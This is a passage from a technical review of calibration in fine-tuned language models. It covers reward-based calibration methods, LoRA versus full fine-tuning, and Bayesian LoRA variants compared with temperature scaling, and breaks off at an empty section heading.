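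The models ranked differently after the reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, either from all of them or from only the 10% with the highest average confidence. Using only that 10% raised the RL model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. These averages weight four test sets equally, and two of those are small AIME exams, so a few problems have a large influence.

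How well confidence distinguished right solutions from wrong ones also changed during the reasoning. In the RL model, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled model, it was useful early on, but later in the reasoning, wrong solutions could have higher confidence than right ones. In the SFT model, the difference in confidence between right and wrong solutions was more stable, so confidence worked well for deciding which attempts to abandon early. Reinforcement learning can therefore preserve, or even create, a useful confidence ranking among finished solutions. But the study didn't measure ECE, so it doesn't show whether confidence matched accuracy in any of these models.

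### Restoring calibration afterwards

If reward training inflates confidence, further training with log loss on questions the model hasn't memorised should reduce it, because the loss again penalises confident mistakes. Xiao and colleagues tested this on four models that had undergone RLHF or DPO. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains a LoRA adapter to predict the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three sources, using five epochs and a low learning rate. The table shows ECE on new questions from those sources, then on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

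| | After preference training | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

On familiar questions, ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. Fine-tuning calibrated all four models better than temperature scaling did on these questions, but on ARC-Challenge it was clearly better for only two. When Xiao and colleagues scored every option instead of only the top answer, temperature scaling was better for all four models on familiar questions. Temperature scaling also takes much less compute, so it is a serious alternative, although it can't improve accuracy.

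A second version of the method also trained on the text of the questions. For the Tulu 3 model, it raised accuracy on familiar questions from 62% to 83%, but ECE was 0.090. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a model can be perfectly calibrated only up to some critical accuracy. This can't be a strict limit for the confidence of the top answer, because giving every top answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy would bring ECE to 0 without changing any answers, as with Model A in the earlier example. The trade-off they found is better understood as a difficulty of training.

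The supervised fine-tuning in *Know When You're Wrong* also repaired calibration after reinforcement learning, which Qwen3 had already undergone. It reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, but this was measured on the same seven tasks that supplied the training data. That data also included examples of the model judging whether answers were correct, so the training taught confidence directly. For tasks with free-form answers, the model learned from its own correct solutions. Training on the original GSM8K solutions instead lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

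The repaired confidence was also easier to use for deciding when to look up documents. In a test on TriviaQA, the model looked up documents for a question only if its confidence was below a chosen threshold. Before the repair, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After the repair, the share ranged from 2% to 84%. With lookups on 58% of questions, the model achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from using lookups on every question.

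Training a model to verbalise its confidence requires a target confidence for each response. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, obtained this target from a probe that reads the model's internal activations between its reasoning and its answer. They sampled responses from the model, replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses. On question sets outside the training data, the ECE of Qwen3 14B fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Rescaling the stated confidence or training on the observed share of right answers reduced ECE less.

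### Calibration in the reward

Another approach is to change the reward itself. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that ordinary RLVR encourages models to guess. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, asks the model to state a confidence q with its answer. It then subtracts a Brier penalty:

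reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

Not every scoring rule has this property. Suppose the reward is y plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 + log 0.5 ≈ −0.19. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions that prevent this. It also describes rewards designed to favour too much or too little confidence,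 which tended to produce the intended bias in its experiments.

In practice, calibration rewards can still reduce accuracy. When Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with plain GRPO on AIME 2024, RLCR had a lower ECE but solved fewer problems. They attribute this to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. They argue that if a model is overconfident and more confident in its better answers, a change that makes it more accurate also raises its confidence and so worsens calibration. However, their derivation holds accuracy fixed when it calculates the change in calibration error. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

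Their solution applies the reward for a right answer only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target confidence combines whether the response is right with the share of right answers in its group, which is a less noisy estimate of the question's difficulty. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method reduced the ECE of Qwen3 8B from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of GRPO and was 4.3% higher than with RLCR.

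*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) aims to calibrate sampled confidence instead. It adds a reward for correct responses that agree with others in their group and for wrong responses that disagree. This discourages the model from repeating the same error, and it needs no extra samples because GRPO already generates a group of responses for each question.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence before reinforcement learning begins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tunes the model on its own right and wrong responses, each paired with a target confidence. The model is trained on the stated confidence in all the responses but on the reasoning only in the right ones, so that it learns to express lower confidence in wrong answers without learning to reproduce them.

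### Evidence on current frontier models

All these experiments except OpenAI's comparison for GPT-4 used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat them on the strongest commercial models, because the companies don't release the base and intermediate versions.

Outside tests instead measure how the finished models behave. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, for example, measures how often models guess when they don't know an answer. This rate differs from calibration, because a model that answered every question but gave its doubtful answers a confidence of 10% would have the worst possible rate and could still be perfectly calibrated. A test of a finished model also can't show which stage of training led it to guess.

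## Does LoRA harm calibration less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA often leaves a model less overconfident than full fine-tuning does. Most comparisons use different training recipes for the two methods and stop both after the same number of epochs, so LoRA may look better partly because it has fitted the training data less closely. In one study that matched the two methods' performance, calibration was about the same.

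### The comparison on LLaMA-7B

The most direct evidence on instruction tuning comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca and on OpenAssistant, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. ECE was lower with LoRA on all three of their tasks: predicting the next token, predicting names in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. With LoRA, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 between epochs, while the calibration of the fully fine-tuned models became visibly worse. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the difference in ECE came from changes in confidence.

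This is one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the two recipes differed in more than the method.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights trained | 100% | about 0.06% |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| Warm-up | 3% of steps | 100 steps |
| Decay of the learning rate | cosine | linear |

The LoRA model that was better calibrated on MMLU than the original after one epoch had been trained only lightly, because its learning rate was still warming up (rising from near zero to its highest value) when the epoch ended. Each instruction set had at most 11,000 examples and the batch size was 128, so an epoch was at most 86 steps. Full fine-tuning had finished its warm-up after about 8 steps.

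### Three possible explanations

Three explanations fit these results, and they make different predictions:

- LoRA may preserve what the base model learned in pre-training, including its calibration, because the original weights stay frozen. It should then be better calibrated even when both methods fit the training data equally well, especially on unfamiliar text.
- The low rank may leave too little capacity to memorise individual answers. Confidence should then rise with rank, and a low-rank adapter should stay less confident however long it trains.
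- LoRA may simply have trained less far. Its advantage should then disappear once it reaches the same training loss.

LoRA can easily seem to harm calibration less than full fine-tuning only because its training has not progressed as far. In the earlier two-option calculation, ECE on unseen questions rose from 0.08 to 0.18 as the margin grew from 2 to 4. If three epochs bring LoRA to a margin of 2 and full fine-tuning to a margin of 4, LoRA's ECE is 0.10 lower, even though more training would bring LoRA to the same margin and ECE as full fine-tuning.

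### Does LoRA preserve the base model's calibration?

Zhu and colleagues favour the first explanation and cite *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023). That study first tested RoBERTa on its pre-training task, filling in hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, ECE was between 0.027 and 0.075 on seven kinds of text, and hiding half the words raised it by no more than 0.03.

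The researchers then fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. During training, the model's average confidence rose on Quora questions, on paraphrases from Twitter, and on Wikipedia passages unrelated to the task. It was highest on the Wikipedia passages, where it approached 100% after three epochs.

LoRA and two other methods that freeze the original weights gave better calibration than full fine-tuning, especially on unfamiliar data. So did two methods that train every weight but hold it near its original value. One adds a penalty to the loss,

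(λ / 2) · ‖w − w₀‖²

where w₀ stands for the pre-trained weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other randomly puts original weights back during training. Neither restricts the rank, so a low rank isn't necessary for the benefit. But both also make it harder to fit the training data, so they don't rule out the explanation that less training is what helps.

The lowest ECE came from full fine-tuning combined with continued training to predict masked words. This supports preservation more directly, although He, Chen and Zhu's method also used label smoothing, which reduces overconfidence on its own.

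Research on forgetting also suggests that LoRA does less harm than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. They measured forgetting by accuracy on three sets of common-sense and science questions. After instruction tuning on code, accuracy was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less, but in mathematics it forgot nearly as much.

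Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA models wrote a wider range of solutions to programming problems than fully fine-tuned models, which tended to produce a limited set. The LoRA models' range was also closer to the base model's. The study did not measure calibration, but if the same holds for questions with short answers, full fine-tuning would raise sampled confidence more than LoRA does.

LoRA could forget less because it trains the model less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested this by comparing models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. With a high enough learning rate, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Freezing the original weights therefore doesn't guarantee less forgetting, because the correction added to them can grow large. A review of LoRA variants by He and colleagues describes work by Ghosh and colleagues in which LoRA changed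 a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did during instruction tuning. Many of LoRA's changes affected how a response begins.

### Newer comparisons of calibration

*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large, using tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The table shows ECE and its spread across runs.

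| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 0.072 ± 0.002 | 0.036 ± 0.011 |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.120 ± 0.025 |
| MRPC (are these paraphrases?) | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.088 ± 0.012 |
| SST-2 (is this review positive?) | 0.035 ± 0.017 | 0.046 ± 0.001 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.104 ± 0.045 | 0.124 ± 0.007 |

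LoRA had lower calibration error on three of these tasks and higher error on two, but only the QNLI difference is clearly larger than the spread. Accuracy on QNLI was almost the same, at 92.6% with full fine-tuning and 93.1% with LoRA. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 99.8% and 96.7%, respectively.

The Brier scores are consistent with this. Trojan and Gebala sum the squared errors for both options, so a model with 92.6% accuracy that was 100% confident in every answer would score 0.147. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0.145 and the LoRA model 0.114. On this task, after full fine-tuning the model's confidence carried almost no information about which answers were correct, while LoRA preserved some.

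Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closer to a fair comparison in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, and also trained two image models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on training and test performance, in some cases only after they raised the rank. With performance matched, the two methods had comparable ECE, and neither was consistently worse.

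LoRA's probabilities clustered more below 0.1 and above 0.9, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a sign of overconfidence. But the similar ECE suggests that most of these confident answers were right. The result is evidence against a large calibration benefit from LoRA at equal performance, at least for classification.

A third comparison seems to favour full fine-tuning by a wide margin. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained the smaller RoBERTa-base to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both methods used five epochs and a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

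| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Reported ECE | 0.018 | 0.149 | 0.152 |
| Accuracy on held-out examples | 67% | 61% | 54% |
| Confidence minus held-out accuracy | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

An average confidence of 0.96 with an ECE of 0.018 requires an accuracy of at least 94%. The fully fine-tuned model got only 67% of held-out examples right, so the reported ECE was almost certainly measured on training examples, which the model had largely memorised. If its confidence was similar on held-out examples, the fully fine-tuned model was the most overconfident of the three. Its confidence there was probably somewhat lower, so the last row is only a rough guide. The confidence figures also come from a single run.

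Steele also had judgements from 100 people on each of about 1,500 examples. When people disagreed strongly about a training example, LoRA's loss on it rose during training, while full fine-tuning's loss fell because it was still learning the majority answer. Steele attributes the difference to LoRA's low rank, but the low learning rate could also explain it.

### Rank, learning rate and number of epochs

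In Steele's results, average confidence rose from 0.76 at rank 4 to 0.80 at rank 16, which is consistent with a higher rank allowing more confidence. Held-out accuracy rose more, from 54% to 61%, so the rank-16 model was probably less overconfident. A low rank can reduce confidence just by preventing the model from learning the task.

Rank matters less when the learning rate is well chosen. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) varied one setting at a time on models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and on four sets of business data. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered validation loss, the log loss on held-out examples, by only 0.006 to 0.010, and raising it to 128 made almost no further difference.

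The same study compared LoRA with full fine-tuning after one epoch, using the learning rate that gave each method its lowest validation loss. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the original model. If one epoch of full fine-tuning had badly damaged the calibration of token probabilities, its validation loss would probably have been higher than LoRA's. This is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning in general, because choosing the learning rate by validation loss also favors rates that cause less overconfidence.

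More epochs changed this. In every model and task tested, with both methods, validation loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose until the eighth. On the harder tasks it ended 40% to 120% above its minimum. Over the same period, another language model's grades for the outputs stayed level or improved. Growing margins would produce this combination of rising loss and steady quality, although the grades are for whole responses and the loss is for individual tokens. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) similarly found that log loss became very large on several datasets in LoRA models trained for up to 20 epochs.

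LoRA therefore doesn't prevent overconfidence during long training. Zhu and colleagues saw near-constant ECE, perhaps because their adapters could change so little in three epochs. They adapted only two matrices in each layer, at rank 8, while O'Neill and colleagues adapted all the main matrices at rank 64 and trained a share of the weights at least 50 times as large.

The adapters in the newer study did not preserve general abilities better than full fine-tuning, either. The ability to follow precise instructions declined by similar amounts with both methods as the number of epochs grew. This conflicts with the finding that LoRA forgets less. The learning rate may be one reason. O'Neill and colleagues chose it for performance on the new task, and it was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

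Learning rates for LoRA are hard to compare across studies because the scaling factor also affects how far each step moves the model. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) cites a theoretical result that tuning the learning rate is equivalent to tuning the scaling factor. In practice, the two may not be fully interchangeable. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) found that raising the scaling factor reached a lower loss than raising the learning rate did. LoRA usually needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, which the paper attributes to a scaling factor that is too small.

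Multiplying the learning rate by α / r gives a rough comparison. The result is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 for O'Neill and colleagues' best setting and 0.0003 × 4 = 0.0012 for Zhu and colleagues' setting. By this measure, Zhu and colleagues' learning rate was not too low, so if their LoRA models were undertrained, the long warm-up and the small number of trained weights are more likely causes. None of these studies of learning rate and scaling measured confidence directly.

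### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would first give both methods the same learning-rate search. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 runs per method. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning reached 84.6% accuracy and LoRA 82.6%. After the same search for each, the scores were 84.1% and 84.4%, well within the margin of two percentage points set in advance. LoRA's results also varied much less between runs. A calibration study at the conventional rates would have compared well-tuned full fine-tuning with poorly tuned LoRA.

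The researchers would then save copies of each model throughout training and compare copies with equal training loss. If LoRA's advantage disappeared in this comparison, less training would explain the original advantage. If the advantage remained but shrank as the rank rose, that would point to limited capacity. If it remained at every rank, that would point to preservation. The comparison would be imperfect because the two methods may reach the same average loss by fitting different examples, as Steele's disputed examples suggest.

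A second comparison would pair a LoRA copy with a fully fine-tuned copy that has equal accuracy on held-out questions, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. When accuracy is equal and both models are overconfident at every level of confidence, the difference in their ECE equals the difference in their average confidence. The test should include unfamiliar data, where LoRA should help most if its benefit comes from preserving more of the original model, and should report the Brier score and AUROC as well as ECE.

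A comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning should also apply temperature scaling to both models. If fitting a single temperature brings the fully fine-tuned model to the same ECE and Brier score as the LoRA model, calibration is no reason to choose LoRA, since fitting the temperature after training requires only a small set of labelled questions.

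## Can Bayesian versions of LoRA correct overconfidence?

Bayesian versions of LoRA remove most of the overconfidence that comes from fine-tuning an adapter on a small multiple-choice dataset. Ordinary LoRA learns one set of adapter weights, while a Bayesian version averages the predictions of many plausible sets. Temperature scaling removes nearly as much overconfidence with far less computation. There is little evidence so far that the Bayesian methods help with free text.

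### How overconfident a task-specific adapter becomes

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, which introduced the first of these methods in 2023, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with ordinary LoRA on six datasets. Two are WinoGrande sets of different sizes, in which the model chooses which of two options fills a gap in a sentence. BoolQ has yes/no questions, and the other three contain science questions, mostly with four options. The table shows the results after 5,000 training steps. The last column is the log loss from giving every option the same probability.

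| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Log loss of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-small | 67.4% | 0.312 | 3.15 | 0.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3% | 0.310 | 3.28 | 1.39 |
| WinoGrande-medium | 73.4% | 0.230 | 1.51 | 0.69 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 0.161 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 0.134 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| BoolQ | 86.1% | 0.040 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

On three of the six datasets, the model's log loss was worse than guessing would give, even though it answered between 66% and 73% of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on WinoGrande-small was almost 99%.

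How often the examples were repeated probably explains much of the difference between datasets. Each step used four examples, so the model saw 20,000 in total. That is more than thirty passes through the roughly 600 examples in WinoGrande-small, but only about two through the 10,000 in BoolQ. Stopping earlier, at the checkpoint that was most accurate on a held-out fifth of the training data, hardly helped, and ECE on WinoGrande-small was still 0.308.

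### How Laplace-LoRA works

A few hundred examples don't determine millions of adapter weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different answers to new questions. The 2023 method, Laplace-LoRA, estimates how much freedom the data leave and lowers the model's confidence accordingly. It has five steps:

1. Train the adapter in the usual way.
2. Measure the curvature of the training loss around the finished weights. Where the loss rises steeply, the data pin the weights down. Where it is flat, the weights could easily have been different.
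3. Treat the weights as a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values, with covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹. F is the curvature, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method assumes in advance that the weights are close to zero.
4. For each new question, calculate how sensitive a logit is to small changes in the weights. If g is the vector of these sensitivities, the variance of the logit is gᵀΣg.
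5. Draw many sets of logits from the resulting distribution, convert each set to probabilities, and average them.

The adapters had about 6 million weights, so a full covariance matrix would have about 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore estimates the curvature separately for each layer and stores it as a product of smaller matrices. A simpler version that ignored correlations between weights did not improve calibration consistently.

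If the logits of a question's two options differ by 3, the model's confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95. If that difference has a variance of 4, its standard deviation is 2, so confidence is 0.99 at one standard deviation above the mean (a difference of 5) and 0.73 at one below (a difference of 1). Confidence falls much more on the low side than it rises on the high side, so averaging over the whole distribution reduces it to about 0.87.

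The variance depends on the question. Suppose that on a second question the difference is 2.5 with a variance of only 0.25, so the confidence is about 0.92 both before and after averaging. The model was more confident on the first question before averaging, but is more confident on the second afterwards. With two options, a single temperature can't change this order, because it divides 3 and 2.5 by the same number. Laplace-LoRA can therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration if the variance tends to be higher on questions the model gets wrong.

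### Ensembles of adapters

An older way to represent uncertainty is to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions. LoRA makes this practical for large models. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, five adapters could share one copy of the base model, LLaMA 13B, which took up 25 gigabytes, while each adapter took up only 30 megabytes. The ensemble was usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter.

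Averaging an ensemble of LoRA adapters lowers confidence only where the adapters disagree. It doesn't stop each adapter from memorising the same training set and becoming too confident. In the Laplace-LoRA experiments, an ensemble of three reduced ECE on WinoGrande-small from 0.312 to 0.247, while Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 0.021.

The ensemble study also tested a penalty on the size of the matrix B that was at least 10,000 times the usual setting. The penalty generally improved calibration but reduced accuracy, and combining it with an ensemble recovered some of the lost accuracy.

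*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles. On film-review sentiment, its ensemble had better accuracy, log loss and Brier score than Laplace-LoRA and made predictions more than ten times as fast, though its ECE was marginally higher. The paper also found that calibration can worsen when the rank is too high.

### Learning the uncertainty during training

Laplace-LoRA adds uncertainty to the weights only after training. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns the uncertainty and the weights together. It learns a mean and a variance for each entry of the matrix A. At every training step, it adds random noise with these variances to A and computes the log loss with the noisy weights. A second term in the objective penalises variances that shrink towards zero, so that training doesn't remove the noise.

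BLoB adds noise to LoRA's matrix A but not to B. Because B starts at zero, the noise in A has no effect at the beginning of training. Adding noise to B as well would make early training unstable and take more memory.

To make a prediction, BLoB averages over several noisy copies of the adapter, usually ten. This averaging improves calibration more than the change in training does. With Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, ordinary LoRA had an ECE of 0.164. BLoB's average weights, used without noise, had an ECE of 0.124, and averaging over ten noisy copies reduced it to 0.054.

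*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both A and B random, but generates the randomness from much smaller matrices, which are nine by nine in the main experiments. A small additional network, called a normalising flow, lets the distribution be non-Gaussian. Removing the flow lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 81.6% to 79.0% but changed ECE by only 0.001, so the flow contributes little to calibration there.

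Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, use a simpler kind of randomness. A LoRA correction of rank r is a sum of r pieces, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. Their method, DALorRA, gives each piece an on/off switch:

correction = Σⱼ zⱼ · bⱼ aⱼ

Here bⱼ is a column of B, aⱼ is a row of A, and zⱼ is 1 with a learned probability and 0 otherwise. At rank 8, this adds 520 trainable parameters to an adapter of 4.5 million. Each prediction is an average over ten random draws of the zⱼ. Learning the probabilities worked better than setting a fixed number of the zⱼ to 0 at random, and the best fixed number differed between tasks.

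Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence*, further reduce the number of weights treated as uncertain. Their method, B-LoRA-XS, computes A and B from the original model's weights, freezes them, and trains only a small square matrix between them. It estimates a Gaussian distribution for that matrix from the values the matrix takes late in training. On four language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-large, the method roughly halved the average ECE of ordinary LoRA with a tenth of the parameters. But with less training data, its accuracy fell about as much as the other methods' did.

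A related method, UQ4CT, trains a mixture of adapters. For each input, a small network called a router selects two adapters in each layer and gives them weights. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs*, treat the average of these weights as a measure of confidence and add its Brier score to the training loss as a penalty. With Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA, the mixture had an ECE of 0.129 without the penalty and 0.050 with it, compared with 0.102 for ordinary LoRA. The benefit varied irregularly with the penalty's strength. Raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 increased ECE to 0.092, but raising it further to 2 lowered ECE to 0.067.

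### Converting a finished adapter

Developers who already have a trained adapter can add uncertainty to its weights without further training. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to the weights, with one number controlling the amount of noise in every layer. They search for the largest amount that changes the log loss on 500 training examples by no more than 0.3%, using at most five rounds of search.

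The conversion works much better on BLoB's average weights than on ordinary LoRA adapters. When Shi and colleagues applied it to ordinary adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.116 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.098 to 0.072 on OpenBookQA. When they started from BLoB's average weights, it fell from 0.124 to 0.065 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.064 to 0.027 on OpenBookQA. This is probably because an overfitted adapter has a training loss close to zero, so a limit of 0.3% of that loss allows little noise. Shi and colleagues suggest a looser limit in such cases.

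They also found a way to speed up prediction. On a mixture of the six datasets, ordinary LoRA took 118 seconds and had an ECE of 0.047. Averaging over ten noisy copies of the whole adapter took 1,114 seconds and reduced ECE to 0.011. Adding noise only in the last layer gave almost the same ECE in 182 seconds, because the model could reuse its computations from the earlier layers.

### Comparison with temperature scaling

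The table shows average results over the six datasets that the Laplace-LoRA study used. It shows training and prediction times as multiples of those for ordinary LoRA. The Llama 2 results come from the Laplace-LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA studies, and most of the Llama 3.1 results come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
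| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary LoRA | 75.7% | 0.180 | 1.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | BLoB | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 0.050 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary LoRA | 85.1% | 0.121 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ensemble | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.56 | 1 per adapter | 1 per adapter |
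| Llama 3.1 8B | BLoB | 84.5% | 0.047 | 0.43 | 1.1 | about 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training-free conversion | 84.3% | 0.049 | 0.42 | search only | about 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DALorRA | 85.1% | 0.041 | 0.43 | 0.6–0.7 | 6–8 |

With Llama 2, temperature scaling reduced ECE by almost nine tenths as much as Laplace-LoRA did. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.046, lower than all three Bayesian methods in the table. Log loss is more informative than ECE about whether the Bayesian methods improve discrimination, since a fitted temperature already corrects the general level of confidence. Laplace-LoRA had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on all six datasets, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. Adjusting confidence separately for each question therefore seems to help, but much less than lowering confidence overall.

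Laplace-LoRA has a clearer advantage when labelled data are scarce. Temperature scaling needs labelled questions that the model hasn't trained on, and holding out a fifth of WinoGrande-small provides only about 120. Laplace-LoRA can set λ from the training data alone, and doing so gave an ECE of 0.021 on that dataset, compared with 0.128 for temperature scaling.

The newer studies compare less carefully with temperature scaling. The main comparisons for DALorRA, UQ4CT and training-free conversion omit it. Lin and colleagues include it in their evaluation of Bayesian-LoRA, but nearly all their figures for ordinary LoRA, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA are identical to those in the 2023 study. They trained Bayesian-LoRA with label smoothing, which reduces overconfidence on its own, while the 2023 study describes no label smoothing for its adapters. Some of Bayesian-LoRA's advantage over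 ordinary LoRA may therefore come from the smoothing. Bayesian-LoRA's log loss on WinoGrande-small was 0.79, worse than giving both answers equal probability, which is hard to reconcile with its low ECE of 0.049.

Results for the same method also vary widely between studies. In the 2023 study, Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.098 to 0.035. When Niu and colleagues ran it on the same model and dataset, ECE rose from 0.102 to 0.172. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it lowered ECE on ARC-Easy but raised log loss from 0.46 to 1.04. A poorly chosen λ is one possible cause, because too much variance makes a model underconfident, and ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

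A shared benchmark could settle some of these conflicts. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) standardises the datasets, the measures and the way computing resources are counted for Bayesian LoRA methods on models that process images as well as text. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses nine of the benchmark's implementations, including temperature scaling, as baselines.

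### Questions from other subjects

The gains shrink but don't disappear when the questions differ from the training data. The Laplace-LoRA paper tested adapters trained on OpenBookQA on MMLU questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. Accuracy was between 37% and 49%. Average ECE was 0.355 with ordinary LoRA and 0.210 with Laplace-LoRA. Even with Laplace-LoRA, log loss in engineering, law and health was between 1.50 and 1.74, worse than the 1.39 from giving each of the four options equal probability.

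DALorRA did somewhat better in a similar test on university chemistry and physics. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced ECE from 0.325 to 0.146 in chemistry and from 0.384 to 0.155 in physics. Its log loss was 1.25 in both subjects, slightly better than guessing.

The remaining error may be partly because these methods treat only the adapter's weights as uncertain. If the base model learned false information about engineering, every noisy copy of the adapter builds on it, and the copies may all give the same wrong answer.

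Temperature scaling also calibrates fairly well on unfamiliar subjects. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, its average ECE on the four MMLU subjects was 0.182, compared with 0.172 for Laplace-LoRA, 0.192 for BLoB and 0.152 for Bayesian-LoRA. These figures are only a rough guide, because the results for temperature scaling and ordinary LoRA must come from different adapters. Temperature scaling can't change a model's answers, yet the two accuracies differ.

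### Free text

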